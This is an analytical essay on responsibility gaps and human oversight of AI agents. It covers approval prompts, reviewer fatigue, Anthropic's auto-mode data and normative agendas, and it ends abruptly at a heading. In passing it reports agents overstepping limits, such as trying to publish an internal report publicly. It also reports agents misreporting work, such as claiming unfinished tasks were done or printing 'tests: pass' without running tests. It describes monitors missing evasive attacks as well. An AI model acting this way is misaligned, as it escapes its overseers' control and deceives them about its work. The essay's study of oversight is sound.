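The gap in *public accountability* concerns the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to what Bovens calls a forum. Case officers who met citizens in person used to have considerable discretion. Automation has moved much of it to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors and whose work the public rarely sees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's stories of contractors who could not or would not explain mistakes in the systems that some US states used to allocate welfare. Suppose a benefits office uses a contractor's agent to check claims, and the agent stops a payment because another agency supplied the wrong address. A detailed log does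 not help the claimant if the contractor holds it under a confidentiality clause. The office needs a right to obtain and disclose the log, and the log must identify the source of each piece of data so that the claimant knows whom to ask for a correction.

The gap in *active responsibility* arises before anything has gone wrong. People who design or use AI may not realise what they owe to others, or they may know but lack the ability or motivation to do it. For example, a manager launches an email agent, sincerely believing that privacy is a matter for the lawyers. Her deputy knows better but gives in to pressure to launch on time. A written assignment of duties would establish whose job it was to check, and training files could show whether the deputy knew how. Neither would give him the courage to resist the pressure, and the agent's log would not help because it begins only after the launch.

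### The sceptics

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides the responses to this literature into those that doubt whether such gaps exist, those that accept them without much concern, and those that find them worrying. Tigard (2020) is among the doubters. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* opposes both the pessimists, who want to cut back or stop AI, and the optimists, who want to bridge the gap, because both assume that technology has created one. Tigard regards moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. Peter Königs is sceptical because, he argues, the pessimists have yet to make clear when gaps occur and why we should be concerned if they do.

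Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp offer a more direct argument. If somebody intended a harm that an AI system caused, or was careless in building, approving or using the system, that person is indirectly to blame. If nobody was, the harm is blameless. Khomkhunsorn (2025) adopts this argument in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* and compares a blameless harm to the death of a pedestrian who runs in front of an attentive driver keeping to the speed limit. The death is terrible, but nobody deserves blame for it, so there is no gap in responsibility.

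Khomkhunsorn also borrows Johannes Himmelreich and Sebastian Köhler's distinction between strong control, which is full and direct, and weak control, which is partial or indirect. Matthias's conclusion follows only if responsibility requires strong control, but Khomkhunsorn thinks weak control is enough. On this view, a firm that chooses an agent's tasks, tools and limits can be responsible for a leak even though it could not have predicted that particular email.

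The driver may be too convenient an example, because he did nothing that would normally count as wrong. If a human assistant carelessly sends a customer's file to a stranger, she is to blame. If the firm replaces her with an agent that makes the same mistake, and it took reasonable care in choosing the agent, no one is to blame for the same harm. A firm that replaced all its assistants could eliminate much of the blame for leaks without reducing their number. The sceptic can answer that a firm that foresees the continuing leaks is not taking reasonable care, but that answer depends on what reasonable care requires.

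There is little agreement on whether AI leaves harms for which no one is responsible. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI to bridges, which sometimes collapse through nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller consider such failures acceptable if the technology reduces risk overall, minimises the risk to each person and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming what is in dispute, which is whether anyone can set standards of care for AI as we do for bridges. Lawyers disagree about this because AI's behaviour can be unpredictable and depends on a chain of manufacturers, programmers and users.

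Khomkhunsorn also sets aside the knowledge condition, arguing that anyone who deploys AI where lives are clearly at risk can foresee the danger. This is reasonable for weapons and cars, but less so for the firm whose agent revealed an illness. The firm may have known that leaks happen without knowing that a calendar entry could cause one.

The sceptics' argument also applies only to blame. Khomkhunsorn himself accepts that AI creates gaps in accountability and active responsibility, partly because people who rely on automation distance themselves from what they do with it.

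### Control gaps, welcome gaps and answerability without fault

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the real problem is a lack of control. On their view, an autonomous machine should pose only a morally acceptable level of risk, and one that poses more has a "control gap". This is useful to engineers because it directs attention to the machine before it harms anyone. But if a firm releases an agent with an unacceptable level of risk, someone decided to release it, and the customer can still ask who, though the answer may again involve many people.

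Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues that we should sometimes welcome them. Some choices are tragic because competing moral considerations make every option wrong in some respect. A hospital manager with one bed and two patients, for example, can pretend that the choice is easy, pass it to a colleague, or make it and live with the result. Passing it to a colleague moves the burden to another person, but a machine given the choice would not suffer from it. We get this relief only if we accept that nobody bears full responsibility for the choice.

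The patient who does not get the bed may reasonably object that the manager's relief leaves him worse off, because he still wants an explanation. Someone also decided how many beds to pay for, and delegating the last step to a machine could draw attention away from that decision. Danaher claims only that some responsibility gaps are welcome, and his argument does not apply to a firm that leaked an email, because the firm faced no tragic choice.

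Maximilian Kiener argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap, because people can be answerable for a harm without being at fault. He calls this strict moral answerability. Baum and colleagues, who include Kiener, apply this idea to AI agents. A person who sets an agent to work can take precautions beforehand, such as setting its rules and the conditions under which it must stop and ask. Having had that chance makes her answerable, even if she used it well. So if a research leader's agent discloses a student's grade despite sensible instructions, she owes the student an explanation of why she used the agent and set the limits she did, but she need not accept blame.

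Assigning this form of responsibility requires comparatively little information. The record has to identify who set up the agent and what she could have restricted, but not what she was thinking. But this form of responsibility applies to many people. The model developer, the harness maker, the university and the research leader all had some chance to take precautions, so the student could receive four explanations that each refer him to someone else. An explanation also wouldn't satisfy those who think a serious wrong calls for punishment. Khomkhunsorn recounts that Danaher had earlier named this problem the "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it.

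### The moral crumple zone

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people in that position may look for a scapegoat. Madeleine Clare Elish described a common version of this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame when the wider system fails, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

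Elish's cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve had stuck open, but the control room indicator showed the command to close it, not its actual position. On Flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, and they stalled the aircraft. The operators made mistakes in both cases, but an account that blames only them leaves out how the system helped cause those mistakes.

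An approval log can produce a crumple zone without anyone intending it. Suppose the harness logs the time and account name for every click. The administrator's decision to open the customer database is recorded only as a setting in another system, with no name attached. The manager's target of two hundred drafts a day is in an old email, and nobody wrote down why the approval screen displays only the first few lines. An investigator working back from the harm reaches the click first, and it is the only entry that looks like a human decision. "Approved" seems to record a judgement about the whole email, when the employee may only have been clearing her screen. Like the indicator at Three Mile Island, the entry can record a signal accurately and still mislead people about what happened.

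The idea of a crumple zone does not excuse every operator. An employee who had the full draft, time to read it and authority to refuse it is at fault if she did not bother to read it, even if her employer is also at fault.

Observers may also judge the human and the machine differently. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car with two drivers, human or machine, killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine sharing control both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. The email case resembles this last situation because the agent wrote a bad draft and the employee failed to stop it.

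The result does not prove that participants were unfair to the human, since there may be nothing wrong with blaming machines less if they cannot deserve blame. But blame for the machine may be the only blame that reaches its manufacturer, so blaming the car less can mean blaming the company less. Participants also judged imaginary crashes, and a manager judging a colleague with the help of a log might reason differently.

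### Missing responsibility and missing evidence

People say that "nobody can be held responsible" both when nobody meets the conditions of responsibility and when somebody does but the evidence is not enough to identify that person. Veluwenkamp draws a related distinction in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), which argues that the existing concept of a responsibility gap is defective and divides it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The names suggest that the first concerns what we can know about responsibility and the second concerns who has control.

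*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers crimes involving AI agents that hire people through online platforms. On one platform, RentAHuman, an agent advertised for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi outside a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30. An agent could hire someone in the same way to carry out one innocent-looking part of a crime.

In one of Krook's scenarios, a user asks for something lawful and the agent commits a crime to achieve it. The user did not intend the crime, a hired worker may not have known about the crime, and the law does not recognise a guilty mind in software. If neither person was reckless, then possibly nobody is guilty of an offence that requires a guilty mind, and better logs would not change that. In another scenario, the user is anonymous and nobody knows what she intended. She may be as guilty as any other criminal, and a payment record or a saved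 instruction might be enough to convict her.

Krook treats both as responsibility gaps, but they need different remedies. One proposal would make users strictly liable where the risk is common knowledge. That could give the victim someone to pursue in the first scenario, but in the second the victim would still have to find the user. Krook would also make the hired workers strictly liable. Since the worker may be the only person the police can find, this could create another crumple zone.

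When the record is poor, a harm for which someone is responsible looks the same from outside as one for which no one is. Suppose two administrators share an account, and one of them carelessly gives an email agent access to medical files. The log shows which account was used but not who used it. One of the administrators is to blame, but choosing either on this evidence would risk blaming the wrong person. The firm might prefer to say that AI is unpredictable and nobody is responsible.

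The claim that no one was responsible would need more evidence than a finding of fault. An investigator may need only a single ignored warning to show that one administrator was careless, but to show that nobody was, she has to find out what everyone who could have prevented the leak knew and did. A firm with sparse logs therefore cannot justifiably claim a responsibility gap and can say only that it does not know who was responsible.

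The distinction also affects who should pay. Matthias notes that society already spreads the cost of accidents that are no one's fault through taxes and insurance, and such a scheme would suit a leak that nobody could have foreseen. If the scheme also paid out whenever logs were missing, firms would have less reason to keep them.

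## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

A firm that wants someone to answer for each of an agent's actions can require a person to approve each one beforehand. The employee who approved the email was working under such a rule. Programmers who use coding agents get approval requests many times a day, when the agent needs permission to run a command, change a file or use the internet. Most recent research on approval is about these programmers.

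### One request from start to finish

Suppose a programmer at the same firm tells a coding agent to install a reporting tool that reads the customer database. The model proposes the command "python3 setup.py", which runs an installation script. No rule in the harness's settings allows this command, so the harness pauses and displays a prompt. The programmer can allow the command once, allow all such commands from now on, or refuse. If she allows it, the harness runs it and logs her answer. If she refuses, the harness passes the refusal to the model, which may look for another way to finish the task.

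*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses the same command to show how little a prompt can reveal. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The paper analyses 290 reports about agents' handling of files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some cases involved both). These are reports of problems, so they don't show how often requiring approval prevented one.

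Some products show even less. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a few prompts amount to "Allow this action?" with no context, and most prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line. The most informative displays are "diffs", which mark the exact lines that will change, and plans. But products generally use diffs for file edits and plans for approving a whole task, so a programmer deciding whether to approve a command usually gets neither.

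She could read the script, which might take twenty minutes, or ask the agent what the script does. *Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026) warns that a model's explanations do not reliably reflect how it produced its output, and that the full trace of its steps is usually too long for a person to review.

Refusing a command also has limits, because the agent may then ask to run another that does much the same thing, and the programmer has to recognise it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and surveyed another 115. They recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes a similar incident inside the company. Its coding agent failed to upload a report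 to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check stopped it.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to achieve it. They conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if she has:

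- **causal power**, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- **epistemic access**, meaning that she knows enough about her situation, including what the risk is and what would reduce it;
- **self-control**, meaning that she can decide on any course of action open to her and follow it through;
- **fitting intentions**, meaning that she wants to do what her role requires.

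All four are matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while a university's admissions software may need only a committee that can disregard its recommendations.

An overseer lacks causal power when refusing an action changes nothing. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options" and give the example of a stop button that doesn't work. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a similar problem in software, where the system records a reviewer's rejection but can still carry out the action. To be effective, the review has to control whether the software runs or blocks the action. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, also warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Overseers seem to notice when they lack a meaningful choice.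 In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without one felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

The programmer lacks epistemic access because her screen shows only the bare command. A screen that explained more might not help much. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who see a system's output before forming their own view tend to notice the information that fits that output. If the prompt describes the script as "installing the reporting tool", she may read the script looking for an installer and overlook the line that copies the customer table.

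Sterz and colleagues count attention as part of self-control, and they argue that oversight is ineffective if the job is so dull that a normal person cannot help letting her mind wander. On this view, if a programmer approves her eightieth harmless prompt without paying attention, the fault may lie in the job rather than in her. Exhaustion has the same effect as dullness, and extreme time pressure can also remove causal power, for example if the overseer has only a fraction of a second to intervene.

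An overseer can have unfitting intentions without any malice. The programmer who is supposed to stop a risky installation is often the person who urgently needs the tool. Sterz and colleagues discuss a similar role conflict in hiring, where one manager must both find the best candidates and correct the software's unfairness. They add that accountability can backfire, because overseers who must file a report only when they override the system may let through outputs they doubt. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying oversight work would encourage better intentions, but notes that designers may not be able to prevent bad ones.

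According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are also the conditions of moral responsibility, so that

effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions.

If that is right, a firm that gives its overseer an uninformative screen and no time to review an action loses a safeguard and also can't rightly hold her responsible for approving that action. She may still be responsible for an earlier decision, such as choosing "always allow" on her first day or never telling anyone that the prompts were unreadable.

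### More decisions than anyone can check

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, a paper from January 2026, describe what happens to approval when agents write code faster than people can review it. They say that someone has authority over a decision if she has the formal right to trigger it and the organisation treats her as the decision-maker, whether or not she understands it. She has capacity if, in the time available, she can work out what the decision rests on, what it will do and how it might fail. A decision D falls into a responsibility vacuum when

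D has taken effect, and no one has both authority over D and capacity for D.

The programmer has the authority to approve the action but doesn't know enough to evaluate it. A colleague who wrote the database code might have spotted the problem, but she has no say in the approval.

Romanchuk and Bondar explain the vacuum by comparing G, the number of decisions that need approval per day, with H, the number that a person can really verify per day. Suppose the firm's agents submit 120 changes a day and one programmer has 360 minutes to review them, or 3 minutes for each. If real verification takes 20 minutes per change, she can verify 18 a day, so G is nearly seven times H. The firm would need seven such reviewers to verify everything.

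As long as G does not exceed H, the reviewer can understand each change she approves. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that once G / H passes a threshold τ, verification stops working as a basis for decisions, and reviewers rely on substitutes such as passing automated tests. The threshold depends on the complexity of the changes and the reviewer's expertise and tools. Romanchuk and Bondar limit their argument to decisions that are irreversible or would have serious consequences if wrong, and they assume that each decision needs its own approval and that the organisation values speed over depth.

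If something then goes wrong, none of the several parties involved can be identified as responsible, because everyone followed the procedure and nobody who approved the change understood it. The reviewer explains that the checks had passed, but one of those checks may only search the agent's output for the words "tests: pass", which the agent can generate without running any tests.

The paper offers an argument but no measurements. It does not estimate τ for any organisation, and its code samples are illustrations. Its central claim is close to arithmetic, since for any fixed H there is some larger G. A firm cannot use that claim to tell whether it has reached the point where review breaks down. The claim that review collapses at a threshold, instead of declining gradually, is less secure. The programmer could spend her 360 minutes verifying 18 changes properly and leave the other 102 unread.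 She would then have both authority and capacity for 18 of the day's decisions.

Romanchuk and Bondar also claim that adding automated checks makes the problem worse. More checks give the reviewer more green ticks to read but no more time. Ticks are quicker to read than code, so she spends her three minutes on them. Over time the review process adapts to the ticks and no longer includes reading the code, which lowers H itself.

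This is plausible if the programmer must still approve all 120 changes and the checks save her no time, but checks can save some. If running tests by hand took five of her twenty minutes, reliable automated tests would cut verification to fifteen minutes and raise H to 24. If the firm trusted the tests enough to release half the changes without individual approval, G would fall to 60. She would still fall well short of verifying every change, but by less than before.

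Romanchuk and Bondar partly rule out this reply by definition, because they do not count reliance on a passed check as meaningful verification. Lotz and Wenzel give a good reason to count it sometimes. A hospital validates a laboratory analyser against reference standards and then does not recheck every result, and people can come to trust software with a fixed task in the same way. But an agent's task changes with every request, so a person still has to check which tool the agent chooses and what inputs it uses. Whether checks help therefore depends on whether the firm has validated them and reduced the reviewer's work to match. Checks can also make the software safer while leaving the reviewer with less understanding of it, and Romanchuk and Bondar's claim is only about the reviewer's understanding.

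Even if no one is responsible for the individual changes, someone is responsible for deciding to send 120 a day to one reviewer. That person could have calculated how little time the reviewer would have for each one.

### What people do when asked to approve

Psychologists studied this kind of failure long before there were AI agents. Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information oneself. Sterz and colleagues note that this bias is especially likely when the machine works well, because attending to something else is then rational. If nothing bad happens for a while, people can develop what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

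In 2022 Green used such findings to criticise policies that rely on human oversight. According to Sterz and colleagues, he analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found calls to limit fully automated decisions and preserve human discretion. The evidence gave little reason to think that people could do what these policies expected, since they missed the system's errors and at other times overrode correct outputs. Training and confidence scores did not consistently help. Green wanted evidence that people could oversee a system before any rule required them to, and he and other critics worried that oversight could legitimise flawed systems. Sterz and colleagues consider the overall evidence mixed because operators in some studies caught the machine's mistakes.

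Much of that research concerned recommendations, such as a risk score for a defendant. For agents, the largest published figures are self-reported by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. The company published them in August 2026 to explain why it was replacing most approval prompts with an automated check called auto mode.

| Users of Claude Code | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approve | 97% |
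| Plans that users reject when the agent presents one for approval | 39% |
| Users who have switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that start with prompts switched off | 25% |

A 97% approval rate could come from careful or careless reviewers. If 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Finding out whether users notice the dangerous commands requires knowing which commands are dangerous.

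Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, recruited through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. The command was refused by 143 testers (13.6%). The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

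The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual, although knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The comparison with auto mode is harder to assess, because Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the study, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect if attention declines with repetition, and it is hard to see how the company's commercial interest could have produced it.

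Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because a model graded the harm and because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

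Independent surveys also find that cursory approval is common. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers in August and September 2026 how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of these, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

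Careful code review did not carry over to the approval of actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing the code cannot make up for careless approval, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the finished program. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands, perhaps because a diff gives them something concrete to check. Reliance on automated tests was not significantly linked to how developers approved actions, so the survey does not support the idea that such tests make approval more careless, though it was not designed to test this.

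Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, were more likely to say they often approved something without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who had not). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This may be because developers who approve freely see more go wrong. The percentages are rough because the sample was not representative and developers reported their own behavior. The true figures would be higher if people were reluctant to admit carelessness.

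In an experiment by Yan, described by Salerno and colleagues, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer and some wrote policies in advance about acceptable consequences. The policies blocked less overreach than either of the other methods, and a human had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions while the agent was running. So alternatives to approving each action will not necessarily do better, even though such approval is often said to fail.

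People who approve prompts with little scrutiny can still oversee the agent in other ways. According to Blockchain News, another Anthropic study found that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. This can be a sensible use of attention, but interrupting the agent can't recall an email it has already sent.

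### Reducing and checking approvals

Risk-based escalation reduces how often a person must approve an action. Software lets routine actions through and sends only the risky ones for review. If it sent the programmer 12 of her 120 changes, she could spend twenty minutes on each and finish in four hours. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* described this as the only approach claimed to offer both low fatigue and high security, and found no commercial product using it. Auto mode, which became the default on several of Anthropic's plans in August, is a version of this approach. It blocks actions it classifies as dangerous and returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

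When only some actions are escalated to a person, oversight depends on how accurately the actions are sorted. Auto mode missed 11% of the planted commands, which were clearly dangerous. In separate tests by the safety company Apollo Research, it missed 7% of attacks designed to get past it, even after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. For some classification tasks, a system can instead produce a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, and a person decides only when the set has more than one answer. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that this improves the joint accuracy of the person and the system on certain tasks. An agent choosing its next command has no fixed list of answers, so the method does not transfer easily.

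A second approach is to have users approve larger units of work, such as whole plans. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual actions, which suggests that they read plans more closely. They may also reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the gap does not measure how well they detect danger. A plan to "install the reporting tool" also does not specify which script the agent will run. Salerno and colleagues mention a 48-person study in which participants preferred confirming at points within a task to confirming once at the end.

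Romanchuk and Bondar suggest making someone responsible for a whole batch of changes, or for the system, instead of for each decision. Their other options are to slow the agents down to human speed or let them deploy code on their own and treat the results as the organisation's liability. Someone responsible for a batch does not have to understand every change, but she has to know something about the batch. If exactly one change in a batch of 120 is bad and she checks 18 at random, she has a 15% chance of picking the bad one. Over several weeks, she can use sampling to estimate how often the agents fail, but it is a poor way to stop a single disastrous change.

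Firms can also add a second approver, and half of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues reported requiring extra human review for high-risk changes. Suppose each approver catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and that they err independently. The chance that at least one of them catches a given command is

1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 0.25.

It would take sixteen such people to reach 90%. Real approvers are unlikely to be independent, because they look at the same uninformative screen and each may assume the other has read the script. Hiding the first person's decision from the second would make that assumption less likely, but both would still see the same screen. The second person may also be more useful checking other changes, since two reviewers can verify 36 different changes in a day or the same 18 twice.

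A firm can test whether approvers are paying attention by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request and seeing who refuses it, as Anthropic did with its testers. Sterz and colleagues also cite evidence that practice with a system's errors helps people recognise them later. The firm has to make sure that a fake cannot run if someone approves it. It also needs more than a few fakes before it judges anyone, because an approver who catches half of them will miss three in a row about one time in eight. The fakes have to resemble real dangers, since people who learn to spot a command that deletes everything may still approve an ordinary-looking script that copies a customer table.

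### What an approval entry shows about the approver

Suppose the programmer approves the installation script, the script copies the customer table to an outside server, and the log records only "approved", as in the email case. If the entry is genuine, someone using her account approved the script. The firm may also have made her the decision-maker, which is authority in Romanchuk and Bondar's sense.

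Interpreting a logged approval requires knowing whether a person approved that specific action. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of its command-line tool had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. If the harness logs an action permitted by such a rule in the same way as a click, "approved" may refer to a choice the user made months earlier about a different project. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so a long run of clicks is not good evidence that the user wanted a standing permission. Each click is only a confirmation, unlike a grant, which a separate server issues and records.

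The entry contains little information about the four conditions. She may have read every line of the script or only glanced at a green tick, and as Romanchuk and Bondar point out, the record is the same either way. The entry also doesn't show whether refusing would have stopped the agent, how tired she was or whether she had a deadline to meet. An investigator who treats the entry as proof that she understood the risk may be putting her in a moral crumple zone.

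Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions, so many firms may not have even this entry. The pattern of approvals over a whole day is more informative than any single approval, though mainly as evidence against the approver. If she approved forty scripts in two minutes, it is very unlikely that she read them all. A prompt that stayed open for twenty minutes is much weaker evidence that she read the script, because she may have been away from her desk.

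## Setting limits in advance and passing authority down a chain

An approval prompt covers one action, so it cannot reveal a harm that builds up over many actions. Baum and colleagues illustrate this with their research leader's secretary agent, which handles her mail and schedules her meetings. Over a week the agent declines some meetings, each for a good reason, such as a taken slot or a minor topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, when time is already committed to journalists and collaborators, so most of the refusals go to students and some lose their supervision.

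In an invented example, an agent receives 40 requests, 10 of them from students. It refuses 8 of the students' requests (80%) and 4 of the other 30 (13%), but a person checking the 12 refusals one by one would find nothing to correct.

Baum and colleagues propose adding "anticipatory" oversight, in which the principal sets the conditions for a run beforehand and inspects the results afterwards. They build on Thomas Sheridan's account of how people supervise automated machinery, which divides the work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning. As a process becomes more automated, a supervisor can monitor less of it without losing the benefit of automation, so planning, teaching and learning matter more. Managers delegate to staff similarly, but they can ask an employee whether she understands why something matters. An agent has not absorbed an organisation's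 unwritten expectations, and a conversation may not change how it behaves later. The principal therefore has to write down much of what a human secretary would already know.

### The normative agenda

Baum and colleagues call the resulting document a "normative agenda". It has four kinds of content, which might look like this for the research leader:

- purposes, such as keeping her calendar workable, with an order of priority for when they conflict;
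- authorisation boundaries, such as that the agent may decline meetings but may not send unpublished manuscripts to journalists;
- considerations, such as her commitment to supervising students, which guide the agent where the rules do not settle a case;
- escalation triggers, such as that the agent must ask her before declining the same student twice.

The considerations are her distal reasons, put in writing. Many come with her roles, so she does not have to invent them, but roles can conflict, for example when a student needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report. She also cannot turn all the considerations into fixed rules. She may normally let the agent decline unsolicited media requests, but not if the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator. A new fact can make a sensible default wrong, and she will not foresee every such fact.

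She therefore has to keep revising the agenda. After the first week she sees how many students the agent turned away, realises that she never wrote down their priority, and adds it. The software has to let her express reasons as well as rules, compare the agent's conduct with them, and make changes that take effect before her next inspection. She cannot make that comparison if the system produces a million justifications that no one can read, even if all of them are correct. Because a written agenda does not constrain the agent by itself, something else must make the agent follow it, whether its training, restrictions built into its software, or outside limits such as a blocked network connection.

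Inspection comes too late for the students who lost a week's supervision. A trigger could have caught the pattern sooner, but only if the research leader had thought of it. Advance policies did poorly in Yan's experiment, which suggests that people may also write such limits badly. However, that experiment covered only one simulated day, and Baum and colleagues expect an agenda to improve through repeated use.

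Agents may also fail to apply a good agenda. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Kilov and colleagues in which language models handled simple ethical scenarios well but struggled to pick out the morally relevant facts when other details surrounded them. They also cite trials of deployed agents that reported finishing tasks they had not finished. They conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses that need this kind of oversight until the software can support it. This demanding conclusion means their account does not by itself justify deploying such agents now.

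### Keeping an agenda as a duty

It is common to design an oversight procedure first and then ask who is responsible when it fails. Baum and colleagues argue that the two questions cannot be separated, because keeping a normative agenda is itself how the principal fulfils a duty:

1. A role brings a duty to guard against certain harms to others, as a driver must guard against collisions.
2. A normative agenda expresses what the principal's roles require of her.
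3. When the activity is running an agent, guarding against those harms consists in writing the agenda, monitoring the agent under it and revising it.
4. So a principal who really does these things is fulfilling her duty.

They combine this with Duff's principle that what a person must answer for depends on what she had a duty to guard against beforehand. When a student loses his supervision, we should therefore ask whether the research leader's agenda was adequate to her role, and whether she inspected and revised it as carefully as the risk required. The inquiry should not turn to whether she foresaw or controlled the particular refusal that harmed him, because delegating dozens of decisions an hour means giving up that kind of control.

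The third step is the least secure. A supervisor might also owe her students a warning that software is handling their requests, and a way to reach her without it. Neither is a condition on how the agent acts. Baum and colleagues already count the decision whether to use an agent as part of the practice, so they could include the warning too. But as the practice becomes broader, the written agenda can show less about whether she fulfilled her duty.

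### Four failures and who answers for them

Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures by the stage at which they occur. Applied to the students, they might look like this:

| Failure | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The research leader never wrote that students have priority | The principal |
| Translation | She wrote it, but the software reduced it to a search for the word "supervision" | The provider of the software |
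| Compliance | The software represented the priority correctly, but the agent declined the students anyway | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody noticed the pattern of refusals | The principal if she did not look, the provider if the software gave her no usable way to look |

If none of these failures occurred, the research leader must still answer for a harm, even though she is not at fault. When the provider must answer for it too, each still owes a full explanation.

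A specification failure will often be hard to tell from a translation failure. If she wrote "use good judgement with students", the provider can say that she was too vague, and she can reply that the provider claimed its product understood ordinary language. Baum and colleagues make this dispute more likely by asking for considerations instead of a closed list of rules. To settle the dispute, an investigator would need the wording in force that week, the settings the software derived from it, and whatever the provider had told customers about how specific to be.

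### Luck and the appearance of control

An agenda and inspection notes can make it look as though someone is in control when nobody is. Baum and colleagues concede that a firm could go through the whole procedure just for show. They reply that their requirements make the pretence easier to identify, because a real agenda includes reasons and a real inspection involves checking the agent's conduct against them. The principal also remains answerable, however good her paperwork is.

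That reply is only partly convincing, since a consultant could write a well-reasoned agenda that the agent ignores. A more revealing test would be to change the agenda and see whether the agent's behaviour changes, or to check whether any inspection ever led to a revision. Baum and colleagues protect their argument about duty by saying that oversight done only for show does not count as keeping an agenda. This is reasonable, but the investigator still has to find out whether the oversight was genuine.

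Baum and colleagues also consider moral luck, the problem that our judgement of people seems to depend on things outside their control. Two research leaders might write identical agendas, and only one might meet a case that neither had foreseen. It would seem unfair to call her agenda inadequate for that reason. Baum and colleagues reply that both leaders are answerable for what their agents do, and that luck affects only whether an answer amounts to a justification, an excuse or an admission of fault. In practice, though, people will demand an answer only from the leader whose student was harmed. Whoever judges her will also know what went wrong, so the missing instruction will look obvious. Dated versions of the agenda would help by showing what she had already learned from earlier runs, but they cannot remove hindsight altogether.

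Baum and colleagues accept that the students need the standing and resources to object. But each student sees only his own refusal, so he may never learn that he has grounds to object unless the research leader publishes the overall figures or someone else inspects them.

The account also covers only one person supervising agents. Baum and colleagues do not extend it to principals that are institutions, to several people sharing oversight, or to agents that negotiate with one another. It therefore does not yet cover a firm that uses an email agent, although the firm could still adopt its practice of writing limits down and revising them.

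### Turning limits into permissions

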